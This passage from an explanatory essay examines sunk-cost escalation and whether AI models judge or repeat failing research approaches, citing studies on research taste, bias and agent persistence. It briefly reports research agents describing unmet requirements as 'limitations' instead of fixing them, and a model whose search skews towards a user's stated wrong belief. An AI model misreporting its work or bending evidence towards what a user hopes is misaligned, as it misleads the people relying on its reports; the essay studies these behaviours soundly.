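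The case for this technique depends on self-justification, which has replicated poorly in large studies. The finding that praise can backfire is more useful, because people often praise each other's judgement.

Meditation is meant to reduce the sunk-cost effect by reducing bad feelings. Hafenbrack, Kinias and Barsade (2014) reported that listening to a 15-minute recording that guided people to focus on their breathing reduced the effect. Feldman and Wong describe their own effect as comparable in size.

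Dijkstra and Hong provide some indirect support. Among 86 students, those who felt worse about the scenarios leaned more towards the sunk-cost options, although feelings accounted for only about 7% of the variation. They also cite research linking anxiety to more sunk-cost reasoning and depression to less. The suggested reason for the link with depression is that depressed people underestimate their chances of success.

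That exposes a weakness in most tests of these techniques. The scenarios treat stopping as the right answer, so pessimism looks like good judgement.

In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, team members imagine before a project starts that it has failed, and each writes down why. In a related experiment by Ku, people asked to imagine an escalation situation in advance then escalated less, according to Dijkstra and Hong. Imagining that one persisted too long differs slightly from imagining that a project failed, since a project can also fail because its team gave up.

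The detector's researchers could use a premortem to write better stopping rules. If one of them imagines that the score levelled off at 75%, they can agree to check whether each gain is smaller than the last. They could then imagine that they dropped the detector and another team got it to 92%, and write down what that team had noticed. Imagining both outcomes would make the exercise less likely to push them only towards quitting.

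The experiments on all these techniques used imaginary or laboratory decisions, mostly made by students and online workers. Larrick and colleagues came closest to real life by asking students about their own decisions, but none of the experiments followed a research project to see whether it ended at a better time.

### Asking an AI model

A language model may judge the detector more impartially than people who spent 18 months building it and have their reputations at stake. But its advice is useful only if it can also tell good research from bad.

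*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this in August with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Models had to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers had rated higher. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, and most models were not clearly better than guessing.

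The human figure overstates how often researchers agree, though, because it covers only pairs on which the raters had discussed their disagreements, felt confident and given clearly different scores. Before the discussions and this selection, estimated agreement between researchers was 53%, little better than chance. Fable 5 also agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. These comparisons are more like the choice between the detector and another project.

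Models do much better when they can run experiments and see the results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight AI research problems and up to 40 hours of computing time on each. The participants chose the experiments, and the same AI agent ran them for everyone. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37).

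Jaffe and Sherburn designed these tasks to have quick feedback and a score that is easy to check. They also chose the problem in advance, so a model never had to decide whether the problem was worth another year of work. The results are a good reason to ask a model which experiment would show whether the detector is likely to work, but a weaker reason to let the model decide whether to continue the project.

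Even a mediocre judge can help with a close decision. Suppose a model's prediction about the detector is right 60% of the time, whether or not the detector would succeed. A favourable prediction would raise the detector's chance of success from 0.29 to 0.38, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 0.21. Because the threshold of 0.30 lies between these two results, the pair should follow the advice, and would gain about 1.5 units on average compared with switching immediately. With a judge who was right 77% of the time, the gain would be about 4.3 units. *TASTE* is the source of the 60% and 77% figures, but it measured agreement with experts. Nobody knows how often a model's predictions about a project like this come true, and asking the same model ten times would not provide ten independent opinions.

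The pair could also spoil the advice by revealing what they hope to hear. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had models answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents. In some trials, the user mentioned a wrong answer they believed but weren't sure of, and asked the model to check it. This reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 42 percentage points, mainly because the model found less of the evidence against the user's answer. Anthropic's Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

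Telling a model to avoid bias does not reliably help. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three older models in *CogBias* and found that prompts meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy by 4.4% on a set of judgement problems that included sunk costs. It is probably safer to describe both projects in the same neutral terms, without revealing who started them or which one the pair prefer.

Good assessments do not necessarily lead to good interventions. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) tested automatic controllers that watched AI agents work and judged whether they should continue, get more information, recover from a failing approach or abandon the task. The paper reports that the controllers raised the agents' costs without making them succeed more often.

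### Whether language models escalate

Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of sunk-cost reasoning, so a model used to judge a project might share the bias it is supposed to correct. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested this in 6,500 trials with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025.

When the model made decisions alone in Staw's case about a company with two divisions, it did not escalate. It gave a division that had done badly an average of $4.65 million of the next $20 million if it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. After good results, it gave about $14 million in both cases. Staw reported the opposite, while people in the 2025 replication by Dhanda and colleagues showed a weaker version of the model's pattern. But the case is famous, so it may have been in the model's training data, along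 with the lesson that people are supposed to draw from it.

Barkett and colleagues also had the model advise an executive. It never supported a plan to reinvest in a failing division, and they count this lack of support as rational. But it supported moving the money to the other division in only 12.6% of trials after bad results, compared with 85.8% after good ones. Someone following the results would support the move more often after bad results, so either the model gave strange advice or the scoring did not capture its advice accurately.

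In the study, pairs of models exchanged three rounds of messages after bad results. They escalated in 46.2% of 249 trials when one model was in charge and the other advised it, and in 99.2% of 251 trials when the two were equals. Two equals might reinforce each other's first idea because neither has the job of questioning it.

Those numbers may be unreliable. The paper lists the average share of money going to the consumer products division as 46.2% with a leader and 99.2% without one, identical to the escalation rates. It gives the overall average as 48.7%, but those two figures would imply about 73%, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The discussion also describes the models' behaviour in this experiment as rational, which does not fit an escalation rate of 99.2%. Somebody should repeat the experiment, using scenarios that report good results as well as bad ones, before anyone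 uses it to design a team of AI agents.

In the last experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years. He was getting divorced, was paying for a child's university education and feared for his job and reputation. His stock options depended on the division. Over 2,000 trials, the model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget.

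This probably doesn't measure a bias. The prompt describes a man with strong motives to protect his division, and a model asked to play him may simply be predicting what he would do, as a novelist writing the same scene would. The stock options also give the character a financial reason to support the division, even if that is bad for the company.

Barkett and colleagues compared the 69% with an even split rather than with the choices of a model given the same figures but no character. A fairer test would remove the character's personal troubles and stock options one at a time. If a company's AI adviser is only playing a character, the company can fix the problem by rewriting the character, but it will still lose money until it does.

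In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) used a better design for separating bias from acting out a known experiment. He gave models classic psychology experiments, sometimes named and sometimes presented as routine tasks, and also replaced the familiar stories with invented ones. In a test of conformity, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never copied a group's obvious mistake when the task seemed routine. When the prompt named the experiment, the model copied the mistake 83% of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer.

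The same model showed no sunk-cost effect, whether or not Bose named the experiment. He also cites a study of eight other models in which the effect was weak or negligible. Together with the decisions that o4-mini made alone, this suggests that language models usually ignore sunk costs in textbook problems.

### AI agents that repeat failing approaches

An agent that works on a problem for hours is in a different situation, because nobody tells it that its project is failing. The record of its earlier work also stays in its context, the text that the model reads before each step.

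In November 2026, Xiao and Yu measured how a record of earlier searches affects AI agents. Each question came with two trails of documents, one that led to the answer through four linked documents and one that led nowhere. Some agents received a record of ten searches along the dead-end trail, and others received an equally long record of irrelevant searches. Every agent could then take 12 more steps.

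Eight of the nine models tested were less likely to find the useful trail after the dead-end record. Seven of them dropped by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, including 15 for Opus 5 and 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The eighth, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, fell from 87% to 23.5%. So most of the newer models usually changed course, but less reliably than they would have without the failed work.

Self-justification does not explain this apparent escalation. Xiao and Yu told some agents that the failed searches were their own and others that a previous assistant had made them, and found no detectable difference in any model. Another possible explanation is that the dead-end record contained leads that seemed worth following, whereas the irrelevant record contained none. When rigged early results led agents into a dead end through their own searches, most of those that went on to an unrigged search changed course,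 although many answered before reaching one.

Failed work can also make an agent's later work worse. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) describes experiments in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that agents carry out through text. Leaving failed actions in the context reduced later success by more than the extra length alone would explain. But an agent can also use the record of those failures to see what is missing from its plan, so deleting it may remove useful evidence.

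*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 to run the model, plus computing power for experiments. The papers' human authors reviewed its work and rejected both attempts.

Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could not have shown much. One agent went through six approaches in 14 hours. Both then stayed with their remaining ideas. AI reviewers kept finding serious faults, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance over about 15 rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response but never started over.

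A single agent can therefore make both mistakes that human researchers make. The detector's researchers would have done the same if they had tested six designs in an afternoon, decided that the whole approach was hopeless and spent the rest of the week documenting that conclusion.

Sunk costs are a poor explanation for the agents' behavior, because they finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of a conclusion. The instructions may also have contributed, since they required a paper and did not allow the agents to report that they had nothing worth publishing.

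Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems, but this agent spent all its money in just over two days. Newer agents may do better, since Opus 4.8 is older than the model that outperformed human experts at choosing experiments in *TasteVal*.

Other studies describe similar behaviour. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 submissions from nine research agents and found that agents often recognised that they had not met a requirement, then reported the failure as a limitation instead of trying another approach. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), based on 800 attempts at research tasks, concludes that agents do not habitually check their results or question their approach.

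*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) identifies both sticking too rigidly to a research direction and changing it too often as common failures. One of its prompts tells an agent to check whether it has been abandoning ideas before understanding why they failed, or endlessly studying a futile one. The agent then writes a policy for when to change direction and saves it for later. Similar self-imposed stopping rules did little to reduce escalation among the executives whom Boulding and colleagues studied.

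People who supervise agents have a better option that isn't available with human researchers. They can copy an agent and vary what each copy sees of its past work. Suppose the detector's researchers had used an agent to build the 18 designs. They could give 100 copies the full record of that work and another 100 only a table of the designs and their scores. If 70 of the first group chose to continue and only 45 of the second did, something in the full record would be making the copies more likely to continue. It might be a useful detail missing from the table, which the researchers could check by adding it to the table and running the copies again.
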